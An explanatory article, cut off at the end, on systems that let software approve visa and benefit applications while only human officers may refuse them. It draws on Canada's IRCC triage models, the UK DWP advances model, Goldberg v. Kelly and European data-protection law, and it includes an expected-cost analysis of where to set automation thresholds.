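# Automated approvals and human refusals in visa and benefit decisions

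## What does it mean to automate approvals only?

Under approvals-only automation, software may grant a request, or find that an applicant meets one of the conditions for it, but only a person may refuse it. Governments use this approach for visas, travel permits and some welfare payments, which attract very large numbers of routine requests. A leading example is Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), the federal department that handles applications to visit, study, work or settle in Canada. According to IRCC's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, its automated rules have assessed more than 7 million applications.

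In a hypothetical case, Rosa Dizon, a retired teacher, applies online for a permit to spend three weeks with her daughter abroad. The immigration authority's software checks her form against a short list of rules: her documents must be complete, she must have no adverse record, and she must have gone home on time from an earlier visit. The software finds such a visit from six years ago, approves the permit and emails her within seconds, without any official opening her file.

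If Rosa had made the earlier visit on an old passport, under her married name, she would have the same claim to a permit, but the software could not match the two records. It cannot refuse her, so it would put her application in a queue, and an officer would open it five weeks later. The officer might find the old visit, or something else in the file that settles the matter, and approve. The officer could also refuse, concluding that a widow with a small pension and a daughter abroad might not go home.

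The list of rules in Rosa's case is the *approval threshold*, the score or rule an application must meet for approval without an officer. *Triage* is the automatic sorting of applications into groups that staff then handle differently. A *referred case* is an application that the system sends to an officer instead of approving. It is a *wrongful refusal* if the officer denies Rosa a permit she was entitled to. A *wrongful grant* is an approval for someone who was not entitled to it. An *adverse decision* is a refusal, or a decision to reduce, suspend or end something a person already receives. Reductions, suspensions and terminations matter more for benefits than for visas.

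### Four ways to divide the work

The Australian Commonwealth Ombudsman's guide for public bodies, *Automated Decision-making*, distinguishes systems that make a decision from those that recommend one and those that guide the official towards one. It helps to ask separately who or what can approve an application and who or what can refuse it.

| Design | Who can approve | Who can refuse | Rosa, with her unmatched record |
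|---|---|---|---|
| Officers decide everything | An officer | An officer | She waits in the same queue as everyone else |
| Software approves, officers decide the rest (approvals-only automation) | Software or an officer | Only an officer | She waits while applicants with tidier records get their permits at once |
| Software recommends, officers sign | An officer | An officer | The officer opens her file and finds "refuse" already suggested |
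| Software decides everything | Software | Software | She gets a refusal in seconds and meets a person only if she appeals |

When software recommends and officers sign, an officer is still responsible for signing every decision, as in the design without software, but starts from the machine's answer. This can go wrong in two ways. *Rubber-stamping* is signing a decision without examining the case enough to change the outcome. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's output, or what one infers from it, against other evidence. The two can occur together, but an officer with automation bias may read the whole file carefully and still give the machine's answer too much weight. Zerilli et al. report in *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness* that automation bias and related problems affect experts as much as novices, often despite rigorous training.

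The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has tried to define meaningful human involvement, the opposite of rubber-stamping. In its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the ICO asks that the person have the authority to change the outcome, understand the system's limits and take the relevant facts into account. This has to happen in every case before the decision takes effect, so spot checks do not count. The ICO also treats granting a visa or benefit as a significant decision, just like refusing one. An automatic approval is therefore normally an automated decision too, unless the software merely applies a simple rule that a person fixed in advance.

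### Approving, part-approving and sorting

Official statements about these systems tend not to distinguish between approving a whole application, approving one part of it, and sorting files for officers. Canada uses software for all three, and IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department* lists the tools by function.

The simplest form is to automate the whole approval. Software carries out every step, including the final approval, for some applications for the electronic travel authorization that many visitors need before flying to Canada. It did the same for some applicants under a temporary scheme for people leaving Ukraine. In *Artificial Intelligence in Immigration Practice*, written for Ontario lawyers, Mangat (2025) says that Canada's immigration department issues some approvals without an officer ever opening the file.

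Part approval is possible because Canadian immigration law separates *eligibility*, which means meeting a programme's requirements, from *admissibility*, which means not being barred on grounds such as security, crime or health. For routine visitor visas, the software approves eligibility, then an officer checks admissibility and makes the final decision. The officer can also overturn the software's finding on eligibility, according to IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications*. If Rosa's permit worked this way, the software would approve her eligibility in seconds, but an officer could still refuse the permit.

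A tool can sort applications without approving any. The study permit tool groups applications by complexity and by the expertise they require, and officers decide all of them. IRCC's example of a less complex file is an applicant under 21 with complete documents and no adverse information. A single tool can also combine sorting with other tasks. The tool for visitor records, which let people already in Canada stay longer, approves eligibility in routine cases and sorts the rest for officers. IRCC said at the launch that it also adds case notes summarising each applicant's basic information.

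Several official assurances are true of one of these jobs but not of another. IRCC told New Canadian Media, for *Canada says a human always decides your visa* (2026), that its automated tools do not make or alter decisions. That fairly describes sorting, but on its own web page the department describes what the approving tools do as "decisions to approve all or part of the application." A spokesperson told Daily Hive, a Canadian news site, that artificial intelligence makes no final decisions. That can be true even while software issues travel authorizations on its own, because the software follows if-then rules that officers wrote, which the department classifies as automation rather than artificial intelligence.

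In Britain, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a model to pick out risky requests for advances, which are early payments to people waiting for their first money from Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. In its public record of the tool, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, DWP says that it does not use automated decision-making and that a human makes all payment decisions. But in the same record it compares the waiting time for risky requests with the time for requests "approved automatically". DWP's claim therefore cannot be true of every payment, though it may well be true of refusals.

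Sorting is the hardest step to classify, because two parts of the Canadian government treat it differently. IRCC's AI strategy lists triage among administrative tasks that are not part of decision-making. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which explains which systems the directive covers, includes triage by complexity where a machine defined the criteria. It excludes sorting by rules that are set in legislation and need no judgment to apply, such as those based on age or province of residence. IRCC's visitor visa triage relies partly on rules that machine learning produced from past files, so under the guide's wording the directive covers it.

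The label matters because a system inside the federal rules needs an *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, a questionnaire that rates its risk from level I to level IV. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk and 41 about steps to reduce it. IRCC has completed assessments for triage tools that belong to an approving system, including the one for visitor visas, despite what its strategy implies. It lists an assessment as not required for study permit triage, which uses only rules that officers developed. That is harder to reconcile with the guide. Under the guide, rules that people base on their own experience and judgment can bring a system within scope, but a tool older than April 2020 might be exempt because of its age.

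Mario Bellissimo, an immigration lawyer, has argued with the department for years about the distinction between "operational" and "decisional" tools. In *Drawing the Line* (2026), he writes that this distinction is increasingly blurred and that automated inputs may shape the analysis even where a human signs. His view seems right for approvals-only systems, at least where the sorting also determines who gets the automatic approval.

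### When the software does not approve

Officially, the software made no decision about Rosa's second application. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* defines an administrative decision as one that affects legal rights, privileges or interests. On a narrow reading, Rosa has lost none of these, because her application is still pending and an officer can still grant it. So she receives no letter and no reasons. Canadian applicants are in much the same position. Yameena Ansari, a lawyer who acts for them, told New Canadian Media that they have no formal way to challenge a triage classification, and that the records they can access contain no simple note of whether automated triage played a part.

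The official risk ratings also rely partly on the idea that a non-approval is harmless. In *Is This Not Enough?*, Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) studied the impact assessment for Canada's visitor visa triage. IRCC's answers gave the system a moderate overall rating, level II, but put its effect on people's rights and freedoms at "little to no impact". IRCC justified this partly by saying that the system automates only positive findings.

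Yet applicants whom the software does not approve may wait longer for a decision. In the UK the extra wait seems short: by DWP's figures, the median advance that the model flags and an official then approves arrives one day later than one approved automatically. In Canada it may be longer. Das and colleagues read visa discussions on Reddit and found people trying to plan around job offers, parental visits and a baby's due date while they waited or reapplied. These posts cannot show how much of any delay came from the software, since the people writing them did not know how it had sorted their files, and the researchers do not offer them as representative. Automation could also shorten waits for referred applicants. If software clears the routine cases, officers have more time for the others, so a referred applicant could wait longer than someone with a routine case and still get an answer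 sooner than under the old system. IRCC expected faster processing overall when it launched the visitor record tool.

Only applicants whom the software does not approve can be refused, so they bear all the risk of a wrongful refusal. Officers may still approve most of them, as IRCC expects for the visitor record applications that its tool does not approve. But Rosa is now exposed to an officer's mistake because of an old passport, which has no bearing on whether she will go home.

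Software that cannot recommend refusal can still influence one, because an officer may count the lack of an automatic approval against the applicant. *Artificial Intelligence and Canadian Immigration*, a lawyer's commentary from Meurrens on Immigration, mentions in an aside that an officer who knows an application's tier might be "implicitly swayed". IRCC evidently sees this risk. According to its *Question Period Note* (2026), a briefing for the immigration minister, the department trains officers to understand that a missing automatic approval does not mean they should refuse. It also withholds the triage rules and the system's analysis from officers, according to the impact assessment that Das and colleagues examined.

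This may not conceal much. When the software approves eligibility, the officer only has to check admissibility, so an officer who receives a visitor visa file with eligibility still open can presumably tell that the software did not approve it. A stronger safeguard is a *blind check*, a review by an officer who does not know how the system sorted the case. DWP attempts something close to this for advances by mixing randomly chosen requests in with the risky ones and not telling staff which are which. Without a precaution like this, approvals-only automation can drift towards the design in which software recommends and officers sign, because officers can treat the lack of an approval as a recommendation to refuse.

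Defenders of the rule can fairly say that a person makes every refusal, which is the decision that hurts the applicant. But the rule doesn't guarantee that the person examines the case. Green argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that such policies rest on an assumption nobody has properly questioned about what people can do when they oversee a machine. Rosa has a real safeguard against a clumsy record match if officers judge referred cases afresh. But if they skim, or treat the missing approval as a warning, the software in effect selects the people to refuse and an official signs the decision. The rule may then move the unexamined decisions to the refusals instead of protecting people.

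## Why let a system say yes but not no?

The main argument for approvals-only automation is that a wrongful refusal usually does more harm than a wrongful grant. Supporters of the rule can also argue that refused applicants deserve reasons and a hearing, that a person should answer for each refusal, and that approvals are easier to automate. All of these arguments have some force, but most support a weaker rule than a complete ban on automatic refusals.

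### The harm of a wrongful refusal

If an officer wrongly refuses Rosa, she loses three weeks with her daughter. If the software wrongly approves another visitor, one person probably stays too long. The difference is larger for benefits that people live on. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), New York City residents challenged officials who had stopped their welfare payments, or were about to, without first holding a hearing. The majority gave most weight to the fact that an eligible person who loses welfare may have nothing to live on until the dispute ends, and that the search for food and rent leaves her less able to fight the decision. It accepted that hearings cost money and that the state probably could not recover what it paid to ineligible people in the meantime, but held that the recipient's interest clearly outweighed the expense.

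The case concerned people already on welfare, so it applies only partly to first applications. A new claimant may be just as poor, but most people who apply for a tourist visa do not depend on it for food. Giving a visa to someone dangerous could also do far more harm than refusing someone a holiday, which may be why officers still check admissibility for Canadian visitor visas.

The public also loses money when the state pays people who are not entitled to it. Justice Hugo Black, who dissented in *Goldberg*, objected that the state would have to keep paying money it had never owed, sometimes to people who had lied to get it. He also predicted that if the ruling made it hard to take people off the welfare rolls, officials would investigate exhaustively before putting anyone on, and many needy people would wait longer or never get on. His prediction matters for approvals-only automation because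 the software approves people without any such investigation. A government that finds wrongful grants hard to undo has reason to set a high approval threshold, which leaves more eligible people in the queue. DWP's model for Universal Credit advances is meant to address a similar worry about fraud.

A wrongful grant can also hurt the recipient if the government later asks for the money back. In 1970 the justices thought recovery unlikely because the recipients would have nothing to take. Computers made it easier to find something to take. The U.S. *Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988* regulated automated comparisons of records from different bodies, including those made to recoup benefit payments. It also mentions programmes that intercept tax refunds. A claimant whom software wrongly approves in March may have spent the money by June and owe all of it in September. If she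 filled in the form honestly, she has in effect taken out a loan without knowing it, and a prompt refusal might have harmed her less. Automatic approval is better for her only if the government writes off its own mistakes, or at least recovers the money slowly.

### Reasons, a hearing and someone to answer

A refusal calls for more procedure than an approval does. Under *Goldberg*, officials had to tell a recipient in good time why they meant to stop her payments. They had to let her put her case in person and question adverse witnesses, and then explain the decision and the evidence behind it. The decision-maker had to be impartial and could not have taken part in the decision under review. *Responsible Use of AI in Immigration Decision-Making* (McEvenue and Mann, 2021), a presentation by an IRCC director and a government lawyer, lists comparable principles in Canadian administrative law: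 knowing the case to be met, having an opportunity to respond and receiving an intelligible, justified decision. An approved applicant has no case to meet, so a system that only approves avoids most of this work.

But software can give reasons. A computer can print "You are 36 and this scheme closes at 35", which is a complete explanation. And having a human refuse an application does not guarantee a useful explanation. Das and colleagues found that official documents describe Canada's visa triage as interpretable, but applicants cannot access the logic that matters, even though officers keep their discretion. Balakrishnan (2022), in *Immigration department's internal 'playbook' reveals vision for use of AI*, reported a similar complaint about Chinook, a tool that IRCC employees built to help with rising caseloads. Lawyers said it made the reasons for refusals hard to understand, let alone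 challenge. The need for reasons is therefore an argument against unexplained refusals, whether a person or software makes them.

The need for a hearing is a better argument for having a person decide refusals. The U.S. Supreme Court thought written submissions inadequate partly because a benefit recipient could not adapt her argument to what the decision-maker seemed to find important. But an officer who refuses a visa on the file alone doesn't give the applicant that chance either. Software can also now hold a conversation, so the argument depends less on whether only a person can listen to the applicant than on whether a person should.

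One answer is that applicants should be heard by someone who can be held responsible. *AllotNet* (2026), a paper on a model for allocating humanitarian aid, sets out a rule very close to approvals-only automation, under which the system may build a queue for human review but "may not reject anyone on its own." It argues that technology can change work quickly where a mistake means a wasted trip, but that where a mistake deprives someone of aid, change must be slow and a human who can be asked to explain the decision must have the final say.

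This does not yet explain why approvals should be different. McEvenue and Mann list among IRCC's guiding principles that humans, not computer systems, are accountable for decisions, and they make no exception for approvals. The public may well also want someone to answer for a wrongful grant. A defender of the rule could reply that a senior official can answer for the approval rules as a whole, whereas a refused applicant needs someone to answer for her own case. That is a good reply if the officer has examined her case, but otherwise the officer is answerable in name only. In a 1992 commentary quoted in *Minding the machine* (Bygrave, 2000), the European Commission warned that what is now called automation bias could lead people to abdicate their responsibilities.

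### Why approvals are easier to automate

IRCC also had practical reasons to start with approvals. *Augmented Decision-making @ IRCC* (Laferrière and McPherson, 2019), a presentation by two of the department's staff, described rapid growth in temporary residence applications, especially from China and India, and pressure from the minister to process them faster. Its guiding principles included proceeding step by step, "starting with the least impactful intervention." In the visitor visa pilot for China, which began in 2018, the processing time for a low-risk application fell from 6 minutes 48 seconds to 52 seconds.

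Approving is easier because the software only has to look for a few strong signs. If it can't find Rosa's earlier visit, it can send her file to an officer without knowing why the record is missing. To refuse her correctly, it would have to rule out every good reason for approving her, including reasons that aren't on the form. IRCC's internal playbook on automation reflects this difficulty. According to Balakrishnan, it advises against automating a task where "reasonable minds may differ", although it also warns that not automating means missing out on gains in time and quality.

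Some refusals are easy, though, because reasonable people would agree on whether an applicant has paid the fee or is over an age limit. If ease were the only consideration, governments should automate clear refusals too.

People rarely contest approvals, but someone who is wrongly approved has no reason to complain, so the lack of challenges is weak evidence that approvals are right. The officials in *Goldberg* argued that most recipients accepted a termination of benefits without challenge, so deciding first and holding hearings later would save money. If a lack of challenges justified automating approvals, it would also justify automating terminations.

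### What each mistake costs

A simple calculation shows how far the difference in harm can take the argument. Let *p* be the chance that an applicant is eligible, judged from what the software knows. Suppose that a wrongful grant and a wrongful refusal each cost 1,000, in any currency, counting the harm to everyone affected. An officer's review costs 20. Officers make mistakes too: they refuse 5% of eligible applicants and approve 10% of ineligible ones. The average cost of each option is then:

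- **Approve automatically:** 1,000 × (1 − *p*), because the approval is wrong whenever the applicant is ineligible.
- **Refuse automatically:** 1,000 × *p*, because the refusal is wrong whenever the applicant is eligible.
- **Send to an officer:** 20 + (0.05 × 1,000 × *p*) + (0.10 × 1,000 × (1 − *p*)), which simplifies to 120 − 50*p*.

Automatic approval is cheaper than review when 1,000 − 1,000*p* is less than 120 − 50*p*, or when *p* is above 880/950 (0.926). Automatic refusal is cheaper than review when 1,000*p* is less than 120 − 50*p*, or when *p* is below 120/1,050 (0.114). The cheapest policy is to automatically approve cases above the higher threshold, refuse those below the lower one and send the rest to officers.

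If a wrongful refusal costs 10,000 and everything else stays the same, sending a case to an officer now costs 120 + 400*p*. Automatic approval is cheapest when *p* is above 880/1,400, or 0.629, and automatic refusal only when *p* is below 120/9,600, or 0.0125. The last row of the table also raises the cost of a wrongful grant, as Black might have wanted.

| Cost of a wrongful refusal | Cost of a wrongful grant | Approve automatically if *p* is above | Refuse automatically if *p* is below |
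|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.926 | 0.114 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.629 | 0.0125 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 0.896 | 0.052 |

The approval threshold falls as wrongful refusals become more harmful because officers wrongly refuse some eligible people. Take an applicant with an 80% chance of being eligible. Automatic approval has an expected loss of 200, however harmful a wrongful refusal is. If a wrongful refusal counts as a loss of 1,000, a review has an expected loss of only 80, so the officer should decide. If it counts as 10,000, a review has an expected loss of 440, of which 400 comes from the risk that the officer refuses someone eligible. So a government that bans automatic refusals because wrongful refusals do serious harm should, for the same reason, automatically approve many more people, not only the near-certain cases, unless its officers almost never refuse an eligible applicant.

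Approvals-only automation sets the threshold for automatic refusal at zero, which amounts to a complete ban, and the difference in harm alone cannot justify that. Even if a wrongful refusal cost 100,000, automatic refusal would still have the lowest expected cost for applicants with less than about a 1 in 800 chance of being eligible. When *p* is zero, an automatic refusal costs nothing, while a review costs 120.

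A government could let software approve but not refuse because it lacks data on wrongful refusals. In the second row of the table, automatic refusal makes sense only if fewer than 1 in 80 of the people refused are eligible, and a government may have no way to check this. Laferrière and McPherson said that IRCC's pilot adjusted its model using data on visitors who had broken the rules, so some wrongful grants came to light. A wrongly refused visitor never travels, so she cannot show that she would have gone home. If the software estimates a group's chance of eligibility at 0.5% and the true figure is 3%, refusing them automatically costs 300 each, against 132 for a review. This is a strong reason to distrust a predicted refusal, but a weaker one to distrust a refusal based on age or an unpaid fee, where the main danger is a wrong record and an officer helps only by noticing the error.

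The ban could also rest on a harm that automatic refusal does even when it is correct, perhaps because everyone who is refused deserves to have a person consider the case and answer for the result. If this harm is at least 120, automatic refusal is never better than review, and the threshold is zero. Most of the 120 comes from officers wrongly approving ineligible people. If they never did so, the harm would only have to match the 20 spent on the review. This seems to be the best case for a complete ban, and it depends on the arguments about hearings and responsibility, since the difference in harm cannot justify a complete ban. But it holds only if officers really consider the cases. If they just rubber-stamp refusals, the government pays for a review that does not benefit the applicant.

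Finally, a complete ban on automatic refusals is easier to police than a threshold. Managers with a growing backlog could raise a limit from 0.0125 to 0.05 without outsiders noticing, whereas a single automatic refusal would plainly break the ban. This is a sensible reason for caution, though it would be much weaker if an independent body set the threshold and checked the results.

### The distinction in earlier law

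The law treated granting and refusing differently long before governments adopted these systems. In *Goldberg*, the Court required officials to hold a hearing before they stopped someone's welfare, but it imposed no similar duty before an approval. The Court was concerned with honest mistakes and misjudgments by officials, so it did not treat a human decision as a safeguard in itself.

By 1988 the worry was that agencies would cut people's benefits because two databases disagreed. The U.S. Congress therefore barred agencies from suspending, ending, reducing or finally denying a federal benefit because of a computer match until "an officer or employee" had independently verified the information. The bar on final denials extended the protection to applicants, whom *Goldberg* had not covered. To verify a match, the agency had to investigate the amount of any income or asset, when the person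 had it, and whether she could use it. A bank account in a claimant's name might hold her mother's savings, for example. The agency then had to tell her what it had found and how to contest it. It had to wait 30 days before acting, or for the programme's own notice period if that was longer, unless public health or safety was at risk. Congress set no equivalent condition for using a match to approve someone.

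The Act is probably the closest early model for the rule that only a person may refuse, and it was stricter in one respect, because the official had to investigate as well as sign. But it did not cover benefit checks that an agency ran entirely on its own records. The duty to verify also weakened in practice. Staff instructions from the US Social Security Administration (1997) let the agency skip independent verification if its Data Integrity Board, an internal oversight body, had made the necessary determination.

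European law started from a different concern, whether a machine should judge a person's character at all. A French law of 1978, which Bygrave identifies as the root of the later European rules, barred government and private decisions that appraised human conduct from resting solely on an automatic profile. The ban applied to good and bad outcomes alike. In 1992, the European Commission proposed a right to refuse only those automated decisions that affected a person "adversely". Its commentary gave the example of a bank that scores loan applicants. The bank could grant loans on the score alone, but if the score was negative it should protect the applicant, for example by delaying the final answer until it had made a "flesh and blood" study of the case. The Commission had described approvals-only automation in almost its present form more than 25 years before IRCC's visa pilot.

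The final text was less clear. Article 15 of Directive 95/46/EC (European Union, 1995) dropped the word "adversely" and gave people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated evaluation of matters such as their creditworthiness, reliability or conduct. The loan example survived in Article 15(2)(a), which allowed such a decision in connection with a contract if it satisfied the person's request or if there were suitable safeguards. But a visa or welfare payment is not normally a contract. For decisions authorised by law, Article 15(2)(b) required safeguards whether the answer was yes or no. So the directive's special treatment of granted requests did not directly cover most of the systems that now rely on the same idea.

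In the UK, section 12 of the *Data Protection Act 1998* gave people the right to require that no decision significantly affecting them be purely automated. If someone had not used that right, the organisation had to tell her that a decision had been automated, and she had 21 days to ask for a new one. A decision was exempt from these rules if it met two conditions. Under section 12(6), it had to relate to a contract or be authorised or required by legislation, which covered decisions on public benefits. Under section 12(7), it also had to grant the person's request, or the organisation had to have taken steps to protect her interests, such as letting her make representations. A department could therefore approve a statutory benefit by computer without telling the claimant that the decision was automated.

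Under the Act, a computer could still refuse a claim, and the claimant could ask for reconsideration afterwards. If the department had let her make representations, the refusal could be exempt as well. Britain had accepted that approvals needed less protection, but had not reserved refusals for people.

Bygrave thought even the exception for granted requests was too generous, because a person can get what she asked for and still lose out. A bank's software might offer her a loan on worse terms than she would have received if it had used more information about her life. She would probably be pleased with the offer and never find out. The same can happen with benefits, when software approves a claim but awards less than the claimant is entitled to. The system would record an approval even though it had, in effect, automatically refused the rest of the money.

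## How does Canada's visa system approve without refusing?

Canada's visitor visa software can approve only an applicant's eligibility, so it has less power than the bank in the European Commission's 1992 example, which could have granted a loan on the score alone. But eligibility is usually the part that needs more judgment. A visitor must show that she will leave Canada by the end of her stay, and an officer who doubts this can refuse her. Rosa faced that risk when her file reached an officer. If the software approves her eligibility, it decides this point in her favour.

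### From the form to the officer

Nalbandian (2021), in *Using Machine-Learning to Triage Canada’s Temporary Resident Visa Applications*, pieced the process together partly from interviews with public servants. Of the 198 people Nalbandian approached, 89% declined to take part, but the department's later publications agree on the main steps:

1. Software checks the application against rules that experienced officers wrote. These look for signs that the applicant may be ineligible or inadmissible, such as a criminal record, and for cases that need an extra document, such as a consent letter for a child travelling alone. If one of these rules applies, an officer handles the file in the ordinary way.
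2. The software compares the remaining applications with another set of rules, which a machine-learning program derived from past decisions, and sorts them into three tiers.
3. Tier 1 holds the simplest applications, such as those from returning visitors with a good travel history. The software approves their eligibility, and no officer reviews this unless the file goes into a quality check or a problem comes up later.
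4. Tier 2 holds applications of medium complexity and Tier 3 the most complex. The software makes no finding about eligibility here, so officers decide it.
5. An officer checks the admissibility of every applicant in every tier and makes the final decision.

According to Meurrens on Immigration, IRCC's Beijing office wrote the officer rules for applications from China using statistics, trends and past files. Tao (2025), in *Fair Process*, a law thesis that draws on documents released under access-to-information law, reports that the Chinese model had 5 rules for identifying Tier 1 files and 159 for Tiers 2 and 3. So an applicant has to fit one of a few descriptions to get automatic approval. When IRCC (2022) announced the wider system, it gave the example of someone Canada had approved to visit in the past 10 years. Rosa's visit six years ago might well put her in Tier 1, but only if the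 software can match it to her new passport.

### How past decisions became rules

The rules for the tiers come from a decision tree, a series of either-or questions about an applicant. Each answer leads to another question or to a final group, called a leaf. To build the tree, the program tries millions of combinations of facts about past applicants and keeps those that were reliably associated with approval or refusal.

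Suppose the program has 1,000 old applications. It finds that officers approved 398 of the 400 people (99.5%) who had visited before and gone home on time. It then splits the other 600 by whether they had a steady job. Officers approved 250 of the 300 who did (83%) and refused 130 of the 300 who did not (43%). According to Tao, IRCC set an approval rate of 99% for Tier 1 and, in the Chinese model, built Tier 3 on a refusal rate of 40%. With these limits, the returning visitors would go into Tier 1, the people with steady jobs into Tier 2, and the rest into Tier 3.

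IRCC keeps its actual rules secret, and it is hard to tell from the limits how applicants in each tier have fared since. IRCC has compiled approval rates by tier up to at least January 28, 2020, according to Meurrens on Immigration, but IRCC's public notices don't include them.

The tree predicts an officer's decision, which may not match whether the visitor would go home. If officers used to refuse some group too often, that group will fall short of 99% and miss the automatic approval, even if everyone in it would have left on time. IRCC can use its data on visitors who broke the rules to correct the software where it approves too many people, but not where past officers refused too many.

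The 99% threshold is very strict. In the earlier calculation, where a wrongful refusal and a wrongful grant each cost 1,000, automatic approval made sense for anyone with more than a 92.6% chance of being eligible. With the other figures unchanged, a 99% threshold makes sense only if a wrongful grant costs about 7,700, nearly eight times as much as a wrongful refusal. The comparison is rough because the officers' error rates were invented and IRCC's 99% is based on past approvals instead of true eligibility. But it suggests that IRCC set the threshold mainly to avoid wrongful grants, even though the main argument for automating only approvals is that wrongful refusals do more harm.

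Accounts of the training data differ. Nalbandian writes that IRCC used applications approved from 2015 to 2017, leaving out incomplete or poor-quality ones. Tao describes about three years of both approved and refused applications. Tao is probably right, because a decision tree trained only on approvals cannot learn what separates them from refusals. The National Research Council, a federal research body, reviewed the method in 2018. According to Das and colleagues, it noted that refusals made up a fairly small part of the data and examined under-sampling, which means leaving out some of the more common cases. Without a correction like this, a model could be right most of the time by predicting approval for everyone.

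IRCC's data team built hundreds of models before choosing one. The council suggested trying more complex types, including neural networks, but IRCC kept the decision tree because staff could explain it. IRCC seems to have lost little performance as a result, since someone who worked on the pilot told Nalbandian that an opaque model had performed only slightly better. The choice makes it easier for IRCC to inspect its rules and find a bad one. It helps applicants much less, because the department keeps the rules secret to prevent fraud.

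The council called the methodology "excellent" and endorsed retraining the model every three months. This is useful evidence about the modelling, but Nalbandian points out that the council is part of the Canadian government. The council also looked mainly at how IRCC built the model, and much less at how officers decide the files the model sends them. Its review predates both the federal directive on automated decisions and the model that IRCC introduced in 2022 for the rest of the world. IRCC acknowledges on the page for its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2022) that the review does not cover everything in the directive. According to Tao, IRCC did not release the review publicly until January 2025.

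### Who answers for an automatic approval

Visa officers reviewed and approved each rule that can put an application in Tier 1. A Director General, a senior official in the department, then formally approved them and became the decision-maker of record for every eligibility approval the system issues. One person is therefore responsible for a very large number of decisions without having seen the files, which is much easier to justify for approvals than for refusals.

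IRCC also runs a blind check. Each day it sends 10% of the applications that the software has found eligible to officers, who decide eligibility and admissibility without knowing about the software's finding. IRCC then compares the answers. Its target was 99% agreement, and Nalbandian reports that the system met this from its launch until February 19, 2020. *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022), an IRCC briefing for a parliamentary committee, says that the department was still redirecting a share of these files for full human review.

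This is a good test of whether the software approves people whom officers would not. If the software finds 1,000 applicants eligible in a day, and officers recheck 100 of those decisions and disagree with one, they would probably disagree with nine of the other 900. However, IRCC chose the Tier 1 rules because officers had approved nearly everyone who matched them, so high agreement mostly shows that officers still decide such cases as they did before. If officers have always been wrong about some kind of applicant, the software and the people checking it will make the same mistake.

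The check also covers only Tier 1. If the software puts Rosa in Tier 2 because of her old passport and an officer then wrongly refuses her, her case is not included in the comparison. The 99% figure is therefore evidence about wrongful grants, not about whether referred applicants get fair decisions. The check may even cause a few refusals, because one in ten Tier 1 applicants goes back to an officer to decide eligibility. If the officer's decision stands, some of them will be refused after the software found them eligible.

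### What officers know about the sorting

IRCC withholds the triage rules and the system's analysis from officers, but Tao agrees that officers can infer the result from the task they are given. The blind check makes this inference slightly less reliable. If a day's applications include 1,000 in Tier 1 and 1,000 in the other tiers, officers will see 1,100 files with eligibility undecided, 100 of them from Tier 1. An officer who assumes the software did not approve one of these applicants will be right 10 times out of 11.

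IRCC's training also implies that officers can often tell when an application was not automatically approved. It tells them not to treat the lack of automatic approval as a reason to refuse, a warning that would be pointless if they never knew about it.

IRCC tells the public that an officer can overturn the software's eligibility finding on a Tier 1 application. According to Nalbandian, officers are instructed not to revisit that finding unless relevant information turns up while they check admissibility or the passport. Both statements can be true, but officers who follow the instructions will rarely have a reason to overturn a finding. Nalbandian worries that this encourages complacency, especially if officers hear about the 99% agreement rate. Complacency about a Tier 1 file is mostly harmless to the applicant, because it leads to an approval, but the public bears the consequences if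 the approval was wrong.

### From one pilot to seven million applications

The department may once have had broader plans. Nalbandian recounts research by Petra Molnar and Lex Gill, who found that IRCC had been developing a system since 2014 to weigh an application's merits and warning signs and recommend whether to accept or refuse it. IRCC now says the proposal that senior managers approved in 2017 was to use artificial intelligence to generate if-then rules that would help with the growing number of visitor visa applications.

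IRCC began with online visitor visa applications from China in 2018 and added India the same year. It chose visitor visas because many are simple, the stakes are lower than for permanent residence, demand was large and the data were good. China and India accounted for just over half of all such applications in 2018. In January 2022 the department updated both models and added one for all other countries.

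By then the system had sorted more than 1 million applications, and IRCC said it made the assessment of routine files 87% faster. This matches the time saved in the Chinese pilot. The figure measures how long IRCC takes to process a routine file, which can be a small part of the applicant's wait. IRCC spent about $15 million on advanced analytics over the five years to 2021–22, much of it on salaries.

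Other programmes adopted the same idea, often with simpler technology. Several used only rules written by officers, with no machine learning.

| Applications | Date | What the software can approve | Origin of the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic travel authorizations | 2015 | The whole application | Officers |
| Online visitor visas from China and India | 2018 | Eligibility | Officers and machine learning |
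| Spouses and partners already in Canada | Spring 2021 | Eligibility of sponsor and applicant | Officers and machine learning |
| Visitor visas from all other countries | January 2022 | Eligibility | Officers and machine learning |
| Visitor records | October 2022 | Eligibility | Officers and machine learning |
| Private sponsorship of refugees | December 2022* | The sponsor's part | Officers |
| Emergency travel from Ukraine | January 2023* | The whole application | Officers |
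| Work permits for people already in Canada | September 2023* | Eligibility | Officers |
| International Experience Canada work permits | Late 2023 | Eligibility | Officers |
| Spouses and partners overseas | May 2024 | Eligibility of sponsor and applicant | Officers and machine learning |

*Date on which IRCC published the impact assessment.

In November 2025, IRCC (2025) published an assessment of another eligibility model, for study permit extensions. The AI Strategy of February 2026 kept the basic design, including the promise that the department's tools neither refuse applications nor recommend refusal. The strategy's total of more than 7 million assessed applications covers several programmes. Not all of these applications were necessarily approved, since the total presumably includes some that the software sent to an officer, who then refused them.

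IRCC also wrote in the strategy that officers would review straightforward files faster, "with all outcomes subject to officer verification." For visitor visas, the claim about verification is true only in that an officer sees the file and could reconsider eligibility. For two of the programmes in the table, the claim is hard to reconcile with IRCC's own descriptions.

### When software gives the final approval

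Software can issue some electronic travel authorizations without an officer partly because so few applications are refused. In 2018, Canada approved 3,943,626 applications and refused 35,371, a refusal rate of about 0.9%, according to a parliamentary reply, IRCC's *PACP* (2023). The software can therefore treat approval as the default and look for exceptions.

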